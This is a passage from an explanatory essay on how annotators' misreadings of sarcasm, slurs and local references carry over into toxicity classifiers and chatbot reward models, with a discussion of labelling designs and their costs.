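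Error rates below one half can still make a model worse. Menon and colleagues compare how far a model falls short of the best possible classifier when it is scored against the truth and when it is scored against the noisy labels. They show that the first shortfall can be up to 1 / (1 − 2e) times the second, where e is now the highest error rate for any text. That factor is 1.25 if e is 10%, and 10 if e is 45%. The result also assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to treat different kinds of text differently.

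The rule about one half is less reassuring when annotators err mostly in one direction. Suppose that 70% of people who write "Great, another meeting" are being sarcastic, and that annotators miss 40% of the sarcasm but never label a sincere text "sarcastic". Only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of these texts get the label "sarcastic", so a model learns to label them all sincere, even though the annotators were right about most of the sarcastic texts and all of the sincere ones.

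A model can also do better than its annotators. Suppose that sarcastic texts with a certain phrasing are mostly ordinary ones, which annotators miss 20% of the time, but that one in ten depends on a local reference and annotators miss 60% of those. Overall they miss 24%. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart will label them all sarcastic and get the local ones right by accident. A more capable model that can tell them apart may learn the annotators' mistake. (It may also know about Accrington's weather from other text, which would pull the other way.)

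We can't tell from the labels alone whether the annotators' error rate is above or below one half. If 60% of tweets praising Accrington's weather are labelled "not sarcastic", either most of the writers were sincere or most of the annotators missed the joke, and the dataset looks the same in both cases. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves more generally that, without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data, no method can learn reliably from noisy labels, and that the unavoidable error is proportional to the average noise rate. The assumption that every error rate is below one half is a strong one, and it may be false for jokes about Accrington.

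### A test with the same mistakes

A developer normally finds a bad model by testing it, but the test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, 100 of them local jokes, and outsiders labelled 80 of the jokes "not sarcastic" and everything else correctly. A model that copies the outsiders scores 100%, although it is right about only 92% of the texts, while a model that labels every text correctly scores 92%. Anyone who chooses by score will choose the worse model, and adding test texts labelled by the same annotators won't help.

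Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data whose true labels they knew. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels and corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a small neural network on the corrupted labels of 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

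When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. It had not learned the mistakes, so the usual test against corrupted labels marked some of its correct answers as wrong. When the coders instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low levels of agreement, its score against the corrupted labels was then too high, because those labels had the same bias.

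Scores became misleading at higher levels of agreement when the items' features were weaker predictors of the true label. With a very strong link between features and label, this happened below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong link, it happened at kappas between 0.67 and 0.8, which the field considered tolerable, and with a weak link it could happen above 0.8. Sarcasm detectors usually have only weak clues, so a respectable kappa gives little assurance that their scores are reliable.

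Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking at the items on which two coders disagree and checking whether one coder's label predicts the other's. If it does, the errors contain a pattern that a model could learn. This works only with three or more possible labels, because with two, the coders' labels on these items are always opposite, whether or not there is a pattern. The check also leaves out every joke that both coders missed, since they agreed about it. Joshi and colleagues had a better safeguard in their sarcasm study, where they scored classifiers trained on Indian annotators' labels against the American annotators' labels.

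### Toxicity labels and African American English

The best-known evidence that annotators' errors reach trained models concerns offensive language rather than jokes. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The workers had marked the 24,783 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the 99,996 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

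Some of this looks like misreading. In "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" means "him", and speakers of the dialect don't find the sentence toxic. Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, was trained on crowd workers' labels. It gave the sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it wrongly gave a tweet a certain label.

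| Label wrongly given | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Neither hateful nor offensive (first collection) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| None of these (second collection) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were harsh on African American English and lenient on white-aligned English, but overall accuracy did not show this. On the first collection, accuracy was 94.3% for African American English and 87.5% for white-aligned English, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the classifier worked better for Black writers.

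The labels used to test these classifiers also contain mistakes. If annotators called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the classifier is scored as correct. The true rate of false alarms for African American English may therefore be higher than 46.3%.

The bias carried over to a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. Nobody had labelled those tweets, so the comparison relies on Sap and colleagues' stated assumption that people are about equally offensive in both dialects. The gap was smaller among users who had reported their own race, with averages of 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white users.

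The team then gave new annotators some of the missing information. Five workers in each condition rated 1,351 tweets, and about three-quarters of the workers were white. Without any hint, they said 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the screen showed the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when the researchers encouraged workers to think about the author's likely race. The workers may have understood the tweets better, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Sap and colleagues suspect that a wish not to seem prejudiced influenced some answers.

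Better labels might not have removed all of the bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect annotations, a model may learn a false link between the dialect and abuse. Searching for tweets that contain words from a hate speech database, as the makers of the first collection did, produces an unrepresentative sample of any dialect in which some of those words are friendly. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) also found that Perspective's scores are closer to the ratings of people with certain attitudes and identities than to those of others, and explaining a phrase such as "his ass" to annotators may not change their attitudes.

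### One model, three groups of annotators

The most direct way to measure what insiders' labels add is to train one model on their labels and an identical model on outsiders' labels. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) did this for toxicity in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. Three groups of Americans rated the same 25,500 news comments, and each comment got five ratings from each group. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and the control group as neither.

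Several of the comments that divided the groups most were sarcastic. One commenter wrote that a man was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All the control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another had Jesus tell people to love their neighbour "Unless, of course, if your neighbor is gay". Four out of five control raters found it toxic, compared with none of the LGBTQ raters. The control raters may have missed the sarcasm and seen only bigotry, or they may have understood it and found it rude. The researchers picked these examples from the 100 largest disagreements. Over the whole dataset, the groups' ratings differed only slightly, and in both directions.

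Goyal and colleagues trained a BERT model on each group's ratings. The table gives each model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck (hateful texts and harmless look-alikes) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments (news comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

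No group's labels produced the best model on every test. The LGBTQ labels produced the best model on two tests and the worst on the third, and the African American labels did the reverse. The smallest differences may be due to chance, since the table gives one figure per model and no margin of error.

The tests are also poorly suited to the question. Other people wrote or labelled the test texts, so a model that has learned an insider's reading can score worse for it. The comment "Since all black people are the same, then Michelle agrees with all rap lyrics", which ends with a sarcastic "Of course!", got a toxicity score of 0.56 from the model trained on control labels and 0.25 from the one trained on African American labels. If the test label is "toxic", the second model is penalised for recognising the sarcasm. Scoring all three models against each group's labels would show how much this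 matters, and the published ratings make that possible.

For irony, the nearest equivalent is the set of models that Frenda and colleagues trained on EPIC, but the tests didn't separate local irony from other irony. Models for different generations disagreed on up to 29% of the test exchanges, compared with 12% for models for different countries. This is weak evidence about how generations read irony, though, because the oldest generation's model learned from the votes of only three people.

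Sarcasm detectors get worse when applied to another variety of English. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), reports that models in the BESSTIE project transferred poorly from countries like Britain and Australia to India, especially for sarcasm. The texts changed along with the annotators, so we can't attribute the drop to the labels alone.

### When insiders disagree

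Some words are an insult from an outsider and a sign of friendship from an insider. Detectors have handled such reclaimed slurs badly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe HateCheck's 2021 test of four models on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The models classified only about 18 to 40% of these uses correctly, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing and few friendly slurs.

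Insiders often disagree with one another, which complicates using their labels as a remedy, as Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities in AI research. For each of three slurs, the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, between six and nine of these people judged 100 posts. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then if the author didn't.

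Agreement was very low. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the three slurs when the annotators assumed that the author was an insider, and it did not exceed 0.33 on any question. Annotators disagreed partly because they had different views about who may say what, and partly because even insiders lacked some of the relevant knowledge. One reader connected the post "B*tches want a lemonade moment so bad" with Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, while another thought it was nonsense.

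The team also compared the annotators' answers with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The table shows the average gap between that score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| Slur | Author supposed to be an insider | Author supposed to be an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective scored posts containing the n-word much as the annotators did when they imagined an author who wasn't Black. It gave every such post at least 0.40. In one of its largest errors on the f-word, it gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 of them at once, where the word is British slang for cigarettes.

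The study is small, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that its participants represent their communities. It had no group of outsiders, so we can't tell whether insiders agree with each other more than outsiders would. No one trained a model on these labels either. An insider's label can correct the mistake about cigarettes, but many of the other posts may have no single right label to learn.

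### Moderators' decisions as labels

Social media companies can train classifiers on their moderators' past decisions, using each removal as a label. If a moderator misreads a meme and removes it, the classifier may learn to remove others like it.

The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook, ruled on such a meme in May 2021. In the "two buttons" format, a sweating cartoon character can't decide which button to press. In the version Facebook had removed, a Turkish flag covered the character's face, and the two choices were that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it. Taken literally, both statements are vile. A majority of the Board understood the meme as satire of the Turkish government for denying the genocide while also excusing it, and overturned the removal.

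To see this, a moderator has to know something about Turkish politics and that the format mocks people who hold two incompatible positions. The Board advised Facebook to give moderators access to local staff who could explain the background to satirical posts, and enough time to consult them. A classifier trained on the original removal would get no such explanation, and could easily learn to remove the two statements wherever they appear, including in posts that ridicule them.

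More recent systems still have trouble telling harmful posts from harmless look-alikes, particularly outside English. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Tuteliq, compared five openly available moderation systems with individual native speakers in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models (language models that screen text for harm), and they did worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

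The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from bad labels, but the paper describes one way they could spread. Developers of multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data, and the translations keep their English labels. If a sentence is a friendly tease in English but its translation is an insult in Arabic, the model learns that the insult is harmless.

*Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on jokes, asking whether each was harmful. Some of the harm is implicit, as in the joke that a wife is like a treasure because you need a map and a shovel to find her. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, identified 88% of the implicitly harmful jokes in English and 72% of those in Arabic. Its overall accuracy was 90% in English and 83% in Arabic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 80% accurate in both languages,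 but it identified a far smaller share of the implicitly harmful jokes in Arabic than in English.

The jokes differed between the languages, and the Arabic ones came in several dialects, so they may have been harder. The same seven volunteers labelled the jokes in both languages, and their majority vote became the gold label. If most of the volunteers missed what was wrong with an Iraqi joke, a model's correct label would have been scored as an error.

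### Raters and a chatbot's sense of humour

Chatbots learn partly from people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers with high scores. In the commonest design, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

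P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user writes "Another gorgeous day in sunny Accrington!" One answer tells the user to enjoy the sunshine, and the other asks whether it is raining again. A rater who knows the town will probably choose the second, but a rater in Manila may find that answer baffling and choose the first.

Suppose 80% of insiders prefer an answer that responds to the joke over a literal one, but only 30% of outsiders do. If one rater in ten is an insider, the answer that responds to the joke wins 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% of the comparisons. The reward model will then score it 0.62 points lower than the literal answer. If all the raters were insiders, it would score 1.39 points higher. It gets the higher reward only if more than 40% of the raters are insiders. The same mechanism could raise the reward of an insulting joke if most raters missed the insult.

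Some evidence from dialect suggests that reward models are less reliable on language unlike most of their training data. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a program to rewrite 1,843 pairs of answers, and their prompts, in African American Language. They checked whether 17 reward models still favoured the answer that was supposed to be better. All 17 became less accurate, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model had favoured an answer that refused to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN, but after the rewrite it favoured an answer that gave the number.

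The reward models also scored the rewritten answers lower than the originals. That result is less certain, because the program's rewriting was sometimes awkward. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one of its components at only 3.01 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Nine models significantly preferred the African American version, six preferred the mainstream one, and two showed no significant preference. This comparison also had a weakness, because the models scored each text without any prompt.

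Neither comparison shows that the raters caused the problem. Mire and colleagues point out that, for most preference data, developers disclose little about who the raters are. The reward models may also have seen too little African American Language in earlier training. The pairs weren't jokes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reward a chatbot loses when its raters don't understand a joke.

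To measure that, researchers would need ratings that compare joking answers with literal ones, and a record of whether each rater understood the joke. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, records who gave each rating. But its designers asked people to talk about their values, controversial issues or anything they liked, rather than compare joking and literal answers.

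Loakman and colleagues reviewed 18 papers from 2018 to 2023 on programs that generate humour, irony or sarcasm. Many of the studies recruited judges through crowdsourcing platforms, and few reported much about who the judges were. If a joke gets a low score in such a study, readers can't tell whether the joke was bad or the judges didn't know what it was about.

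## Which labelling designs reduce the errors?

A labelling project can try to reduce missed jokes at every stage, from choosing the texts to publishing the annotators' votes. Many projects adopt such measures without testing them. In a proper test, two similar groups of annotators would label the same texts, one group with the measure and one without. Researchers would then check both sets of labels against something other than agreement among the annotators, such as labels from each text's author.

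### Choosing the texts

A project needs enough local jokes in its sample to measure how well its annotators label them. Suppose that one text in ten depends on local knowledge and that outsiders label 32% of those correctly. A random check of 500 texts would contain about 50 local ones, and the estimate of outsiders' accuracy on them would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 500 local texts, the margin falls to about four points. Collecting extra local texts shows where the labels are wrong, though it doesn't correct them. To estimate accuracy on the whole dataset, the project then has to weight the local texts down to their real share.

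The people who select memes for a dataset need to know the culture the memes come from. For *BanglaMemeX*, Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gathered 105,835 images from public Bangla-language groups and pages and reduced them to 3,000 memes. One of the memes they kept plays on a phrase that means praying in congregation and also suggests joining the Jamaat-e-Islami party. The largest cut removed 72,392 images whose text wasn't entirely in Bangla, including memes that mix it with English, so a common style of joke is missing. The team also removed 18,987 "literal" memes, whose meaning was plain from the picture and caption. A screener who misses a joke will discard the meme as literal. The team used native speakers for this step, and they discussed the doubtful cases.

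The choice of sources can also make labelling look easier than it is. In the Yoruba dataset *Yor-Sarc*, 285 of the 436 texts (65%) come from BBC News Yoruba. Professional editors edited these texts, and native speakers probably agree on how to label them more readily than they would for slang. Leaving out political memes, as Dipto and colleagues did for MemeCULT-1K, can have the same effect.

### Choosing the annotators

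Oprea and Magdy's experiment on tweets labelled by the people who wrote them is still the best controlled test of recruiting annotators who share the writer's background. Non-native speakers did worse than readers matched to the writer, but swapping British and American readers made no significant difference. The closest matches were not always the best readers, as young American women caught 63% of the sarcasm in young American men's tweets, while other young American men caught 51%.

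Nationality is therefore a weak guide to an annotator's cultural knowledge, at least between two countries that share a language and much of their television. Some projects also ask about upbringing and community. Sakib and colleagues chose three students who were native speakers, lived in Bangladesh, and knew the local meme formats and public debates. *Yor-Sarc* used three native speakers with different dialect backgrounds. Surge AI says that it relabelled GoEmotions with native speakers of American English who were also heavy users of Reddit. Requiring Reddit use is sensible, since many Americans have never seen the more specialised forums. But none of the three projects describes having outsiders label the same items, so we can't tell how much the choice of annotators improved the labels.

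*Yor-Sarc* reports high agreement. All three annotators gave the same label to 83% of the texts, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.766. Its best pair of annotators reached a kappa of 0.874, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 in earlier work on English. The paper attributes the difference to its procedure and the native speakers' cultural knowledge. That may be right, but the English texts were different and probably harder. High agreement also doesn't prove the labels are accurate, and the paper doesn't compare them with what the writers meant.

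In a language with many dialects, a project can send each text to people who speak its dialect. Keleg and colleagues cite two studies of Arabic that recommend identifying a text's dialect first. But Abu Farha and Magdy's results suggest that dialect is difficult to identify from writing alone. Their one Gulf speaker recognised 89% of the Gulf texts, but Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of the Levantine ones and often took them for Gulf Arabic. Where possible, it would be safer to ask the author or use the place where the text was posted.

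### Entrance tests

An entrance test checks what annotators can do, whatever their background. Surge AI says it gave its workers exams on sarcasm, idioms, profanity and memes, and admitted only those who understood comments like the one about "Orange man". The company doesn't report how people who failed would have labelled the data.

Abu Farha and Magdy also required annotators to answer every question on a test correctly before they could start. The questions were clear-cut, and those who passed still scored only 0.48 to 0.58 F1 on sarcasm. The test was meant to keep out people who clicked at random, and presumably did, but it did not select people who could recognise difficult sarcasm.

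The choice of questions matters more than the pass mark. Suppose insiders answer 80% of questions about local jokes correctly, outsiders answer 40% correctly, and the pass mark is eight out of ten. About 68% of insiders will pass, but only about 1% of outsiders. If the questions are about ordinary sarcasm, which both groups get right 80% of the time, about 68% of each group will pass, so the test won't separate them. Raising the pass mark to ten out of ten on the local questions would also exclude nearly 90% of insiders.

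A test also measures knowledge of only the references it includes. Someone who knows who "Orange man" is may not recognise Harlem or Terri Schiavo. Researchers who write their own answer key also decide which reading is correct, so they may hire people who share their mistakes. Questions based on author-labelled texts avoid this problem, but such texts are expensive to collect and workers can pass the answers on.

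### Showing the thread or the image

Oprea and Magdy also tested the effect of context. In their survey, one group of readers saw only the text of each tweet. The other group had to open each tweet on Twitter and were invited to look at the surrounding tweets and the author's profile. Each group made 90 judgements of sarcastic tweets and 270 of non-sarcastic ones, and we can calculate how many were right from the published scores.

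| Readers | Sarcasm caught, text only | Sarcasm caught, with context | False alarms, text only | False alarms, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *British women's tweets* | | | | |
| Same background | 57 | 65 | 31 | 48 |
| Not native in English | 56 | 65 | 58 | 65 |
| Different age, gender and country | 56 | 67 | 67 | 66 |
| *American men's tweets* | | | | |
| Same background | 46 | 53 | 54 | 70 |
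| Not native in English | 49 | 60 | 89 | 87 |
| Different age, gender and country | 42 | 58 | 76 | 85 |

All six groups in the table caught more sarcasm with context. Readers who differed from the author in age, gender and country gained the most. Their F1 rose from 0.526 to 0.601 on the British tweets and from 0.404 to 0.498 on the American ones, and they no longer differed significantly from the matched readers on that measure. They still raised more false alarms than matched readers who had seen only the text.

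The matched readers gained little overall because they also labelled more sincere tweets as sarcastic. Their F1 stayed at 0.640 on the British tweets and rose only from 0.484 to 0.498 on the American ones. Being invited to look for clues may have made them suspicious, or a sarcastic profile may have made a sincere tweet look sarcastic. Context didn't help older British women, who scored 0.548 without it and 0.540 with it.

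Extra context also takes time to read. Readers who had to open the tweets took about seven minutes longer per survey. The context may not help people who can't follow it, and a long thread full of unfamiliar slang can give them more to misunderstand. The mostly Japanese volunteers tested by Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues recognised hardly any more sarcasm when they saw the preceding discussion, and they misjudged more of the sincere comments.

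Projects also have to choose what context to show annotators. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016), a survey, divides the context that developers had given to sarcasm detectors into the author's earlier texts, the conversation and the topic. A labelling screen could offer the same three kinds. Understanding the comment about traps required the photograph it replied to, while understanding the comment about Ted Cruz required the writer's history. A button for each kind would let annotators open only the context they need, and a record of who pressed each button would show which texts were hard to understand.

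When the original thread is gone, an insider can write a short note instead. Dipto and colleagues had 13 trained annotators write a context note and three separate explanations for each of their 1,000 memes. They tested the notes on models rather than on human annotators. Adding the note raised the average rating for explaining a meme from 2.57 to 3.43 out of 5 across the nine models they scored this way. The notes helped least with wordplay and dialect. The improvement may be partly inflated, because the people who wrote the notes had also worked on the reference explanations, and a note can contain part of the answer.

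### Look-ups and "I don't know"

Annotators who are allowed to search the web can easily look up an unfamiliar name or word, but only if they notice that they don't know it. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, the Indian linguists looked up slang and jargon but still disagreed with the American labels on about a fifth of the tweets. They might have disagreed more often without looking words up, but nobody tested this.

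Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, required annotators to check Chinese memes for public figures, landmarks, events and artworks, and to write down relevant background from online encyclopedias. A checklist like this can help annotators catch references they would otherwise have passed over without feeling any need to search.

Looking up names won't catch everything. One of the memes shows cute plush toys with a caption that calls the reader a "vegetable dog". In Chinese internet slang, "vegetable" means unskilled. The phrase contains no name to look up, so a reader who doesn't know the slang misses the insult. Wang and colleagues also built a collection of slang and offensive terms, which they gave to models. A project could show these entries to its annotators whenever a listed word appears, so that one person's search helps everyone who labels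 a similar meme later.

An "I don't understand this" button lets annotators report the gaps they notice in their own knowledge. It has to be separate from "neutral", to avoid the confusion in GoEmotions, and should also be separate from any button for upsetting content. The BanglaMemeX interface has a button that lets annotators skip distressing memes, and it asks them to rate their confidence from one to five stars for each meme they finish. Memes with low ratings could go to another annotator.

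Annotators may overuse an "I don't understand" button to skip hard texts, or avoid it if they think using it will lose them work. Paying the same for this answer as for any other removes that reason to avoid it. But someone who takes the Accrington tweet at face value won't press the button, so other ways of finding local jokes are needed too.

### Asking what the joke means

Annotators should answer "Do you understand this?" before "Is it funny?", because a low funniness score could otherwise mean either that they missed the joke or that they understood it and weren't amused. A yes-or-no answer is quick to collect but unreliable, since people who miss a joke often think they have understood the text. Multiple-choice answers can reveal the joke, as they may have done in the MemeBridge study. A short explanation in the annotator's own words is better evidence of understanding.

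In BanglaMemeX, annotators first select and describe the part of the image that carries the figurative meaning. They then type out the caption and explain its figurative meaning before rating the meme for humour, sarcasm and offence. In one meme, a crowd of figures descending from the sky represents mosquitoes attacking somebody who has tried to sleep without a net. An annotator who wrote "people are falling" would have revealed the misunderstanding before giving a score.

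These steps took the three annotators about ten minutes per meme, or some 1,500 hours in total, and ended with each annotator writing a one-sentence explanation in Bangla. Sakib and colleagues don't describe a second set of labels collected without the extra steps, so we can't say whether the extra work made the labels more accurate. It does give other people a way to check them.

Whether collecting explanations reduces the errors depends on what happens to the unusual ones. Sakib and colleagues sent explanations back for revision if their average score was below 3.5 out of 5. They also measured how similar the annotators' explanations were and seem to have kept the one most like the others. This removes eccentric readings, but it is also a kind of majority vote. If only one of three people recognises a reference, that person's explanation will be the least similar and will be discarded.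 Dipto and colleagues keep three explanations for each meme, so a lone insider's reading is more likely to be kept, although they too checked the explanations by majority agreement.

Wang and colleagues ask for two opposing explanations of every meme: why it seems harmless, as a reader without the cultural background might think, and how it could do harm. An annotator who can write both has shown some knowledge of the reference and of how people might miss it. A second person then checks the slang and cultural references and edits the text.

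People who are asked to look for harm may find it where there is none. Reviewers rated the persuasiveness of harmful readings of memes labelled harmless at 3.27 out of 5 on average. Harmless readings of the same memes averaged 4.71, so the better reading usually stood out. But many wrong labels can still be given a fairly persuasive explanation, so having one isn't enough reason to accept a label. Models can also write persuasive explanations for wrong labels.

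### Calibration rounds

In a calibration round, annotators label the same small set of items and then discuss where they differ. *Yor-Sarc* used 20 examples to develop its guidelines, and BanglaMemeX used 50 memes. Wang and colleagues held three calibration rounds of 100 memes each.

The discussions help most when annotators understand an item but apply the label differently. They can agree, for example, on whether gentle teasing counts as sarcasm. BanglaMemeX illustrates its "little sarcastic" label with a meme about people whose attention drifts from the closing prayer to the sweets during Ramadan. An annotator could easily have understood the joke and still labelled it "not sarcastic".

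Discussion rounds don't remove all differences. The *Yor-Sarc* annotators had discussed their examples, but the share of texts each one labelled as sarcastic still ranged from 31% to 46%. Wang and colleagues describe their rounds as a way to reduce subjective bias, but their account of the dataset doesn't include scores from before and after. The closest thing to a controlled test is an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more often about hate speech. It tested written rules rather than discussion, and it didn't measure accuracy.

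Discussion can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose one annotator in three recognises a local joke. All three will end up with the right label if that person explains the joke to the others, but with the wrong one if the others persuade that person that it isn't a joke. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases. To check accuracy as well, a project could set aside 50 texts labelled by the people who wrote them, then have every annotator label half of them before the discussion and the other half afterwards.

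### Asking the author

Asking authors to label their own texts avoids the problem of recognising a stranger's sarcasm. It can also supply facts that no annotator could be expected to know. One tweet that Oprea and Magdy collected reads "Guess they are not rich enough to get their precious cars in a garage." Its author explained that the owners had put spikes on trees to keep birds away from their cars. Local annotators would not have helped much unless they had heard about the spikes.

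But researchers often struggle to reach authors to ask what they meant, as with a dataset of 58,000 old Reddit comments. Texts that authors volunteer for a study may also differ from the rest of what they write.

A project can use both kinds of label. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) describes a dataset of replies to imagined situations that has both. Inventing the situations makes author labels easy to collect but removes most of the local references. For real posts, a few hundred author-labelled texts may be enough for a test set. The project could then train on cheaper labels and use the test set to measure how often such labels differ from the authors' own.

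### Publishing the votes

Releasing each annotator's labels lets other people find errors, though it doesn't correct them. Much of what we know about the GoEmotions labels comes from its raw votes. *Yor-Sarc* also keeps its annotators' individual decisions and turns them into soft labels. Storing the votes costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to discard them.

The votes are more useful when readers know something about who cast them. Loakman and colleagues checked 17 papers in which people had judged computer-generated humour, irony or sarcasm. Only seven papers reported anything about the judges' backgrounds, and none gave their age or gender. Four described any training. One paper described recruiting everyone on a platform who was registered in a particular country, but withheld the country's name.

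Loakman and colleagues recommend a standard statement covering the judges' number, recruitment, pay, training, languages, age, gender and cultural background, along with the definitions they used and how far they agreed. Because of the risk to privacy, they also advise against collecting more detail than necessary. A ten-year age band is enough, for example, and a hometown usually isn't needed. Even a few details can identify someone in a small community, so a project may have to publish only broad groups. For jokes, a record of whether each annotator knew the reference would be more useful than any of these details.

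### A budget for 10,000 texts

Insiders may cost more than outsiders, so a project has to decide where to use them. Suppose it has 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 depend on local knowledge. An outsider's vote costs $0.10 and an insider's costs $0.40. Outsiders label ordinary texts correctly 80% of the time and local ones 40% of the time, while insiders are right 80% of the time on both. Errors are independent, and the majority vote decides each label.

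The project could also have outsiders label everything, then pay five insiders to relabel 1,500 flagged texts and use the insiders' majority label for those. This costs $5,000 + 1,500 × 5 × $0.40 = $8,000. If 70% of the local texts are flagged, accuracy on all local texts is 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 32%, or about 75%.

| Design | Cost | Accuracy, ordinary texts | Accuracy, local texts | Accuracy, whole dataset |
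|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider vote per text | $4,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Five outsider votes per text | $5,000 | 94% | 32% | 88% |
| Five outsider votes, then five insider votes on 1,500 flagged texts | $8,000 | 94% | 75% | 92% |
| Three insider votes per text | $12,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Five insider votes per text | $20,000 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The two-stage design costs an extra $3,000 and corrects about 440 local texts, at roughly $7 each. Using five insiders for every text costs another $12,000 and corrects about 190 more, at around $64 each. If only local jokes matter to a project, a single insider vote per text would be better, and it is the cheapest option in the table.

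The result depends heavily on how well the flags pick out local texts. Random flags would catch only 15% of them, and accuracy on local texts would be about 41%. Joshi and colleagues' program predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance. Disagreement among the outsiders is also a poor flag. With the error rates above, five outsiders would split on 91% of the local texts, but also on 67% of the ordinary ones. Sending every split text to insiders would bring the total cost to about $18,900, nearly as much as using insiders for everything. If the outsiders tend to miss the same jokes, they will agree on many local texts, which would then go unflagged.

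A mixture of signals seems more promising: the forum a text came from, names on a list compiled by insiders, requests for context, and "I don't understand" answers. A project can measure whether these would catch 70% of local texts by giving insiders a random sample of unflagged texts. It should do so because the local texts they miss are likely to be the ones outsiders confidently misread. If outsiders got all 300 unflagged local texts wrong, accuracy on local texts would be 66% rather than 75%.

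The project can save money by flagging some texts in advance and sending them straight to insiders. Doing this for all 1,500 would save $750 in outsider votes. The assumed prices also matter, since Sakib and colleagues paid their insiders 5 taka (about 4 US cents) per meme, less than outsiders cost in this example.

### Objections to relying on insiders

The most practical objection to relying on insiders is that there may not be enough of them. Abu Farha and Magdy invited any native Arabic speaker who could pass their test, and collected five labels for each text. Only 62 of the 880 labels on Gulf texts came from their one Gulf speaker, so at least 114 of the 176 texts had no label from a Gulf speaker.

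Using insiders only for flagged texts cuts their work in the budget above from 50,000 votes to 7,500, so a project needs fewer of them. BanglaMemeX limited each annotator to about 40 to 50 memes a day. At 45 a day, ten insiders would need about 17 working days instead of 111. They could work much faster if they didn't have to write explanations, and a project could ask for explanations only when the insiders disagreed.

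Annotators who know the culture can also miss the same things. The three BanglaMemeX annotators were linguistics students aged 21 to 24 at the same university. The guidelines' example of a "very funny" meme suggests that India would play a match without fixing it only in an alternate world. An Indian reader might get the joke but find it mainly insulting.

Another of their examples is labelled "hateful", a term the guidelines reserve for attacks on people because of their religion, nationality or other group membership. The researchers describe the meme as expressing contempt for one man because of his remarks against Bangladesh on Indian television. That sounds more like a personal insult, and the annotators may have been harsher because they cared about the subject. Yet "hateful" had the highest agreement of any label in the dataset, with a kappa of 0.81.

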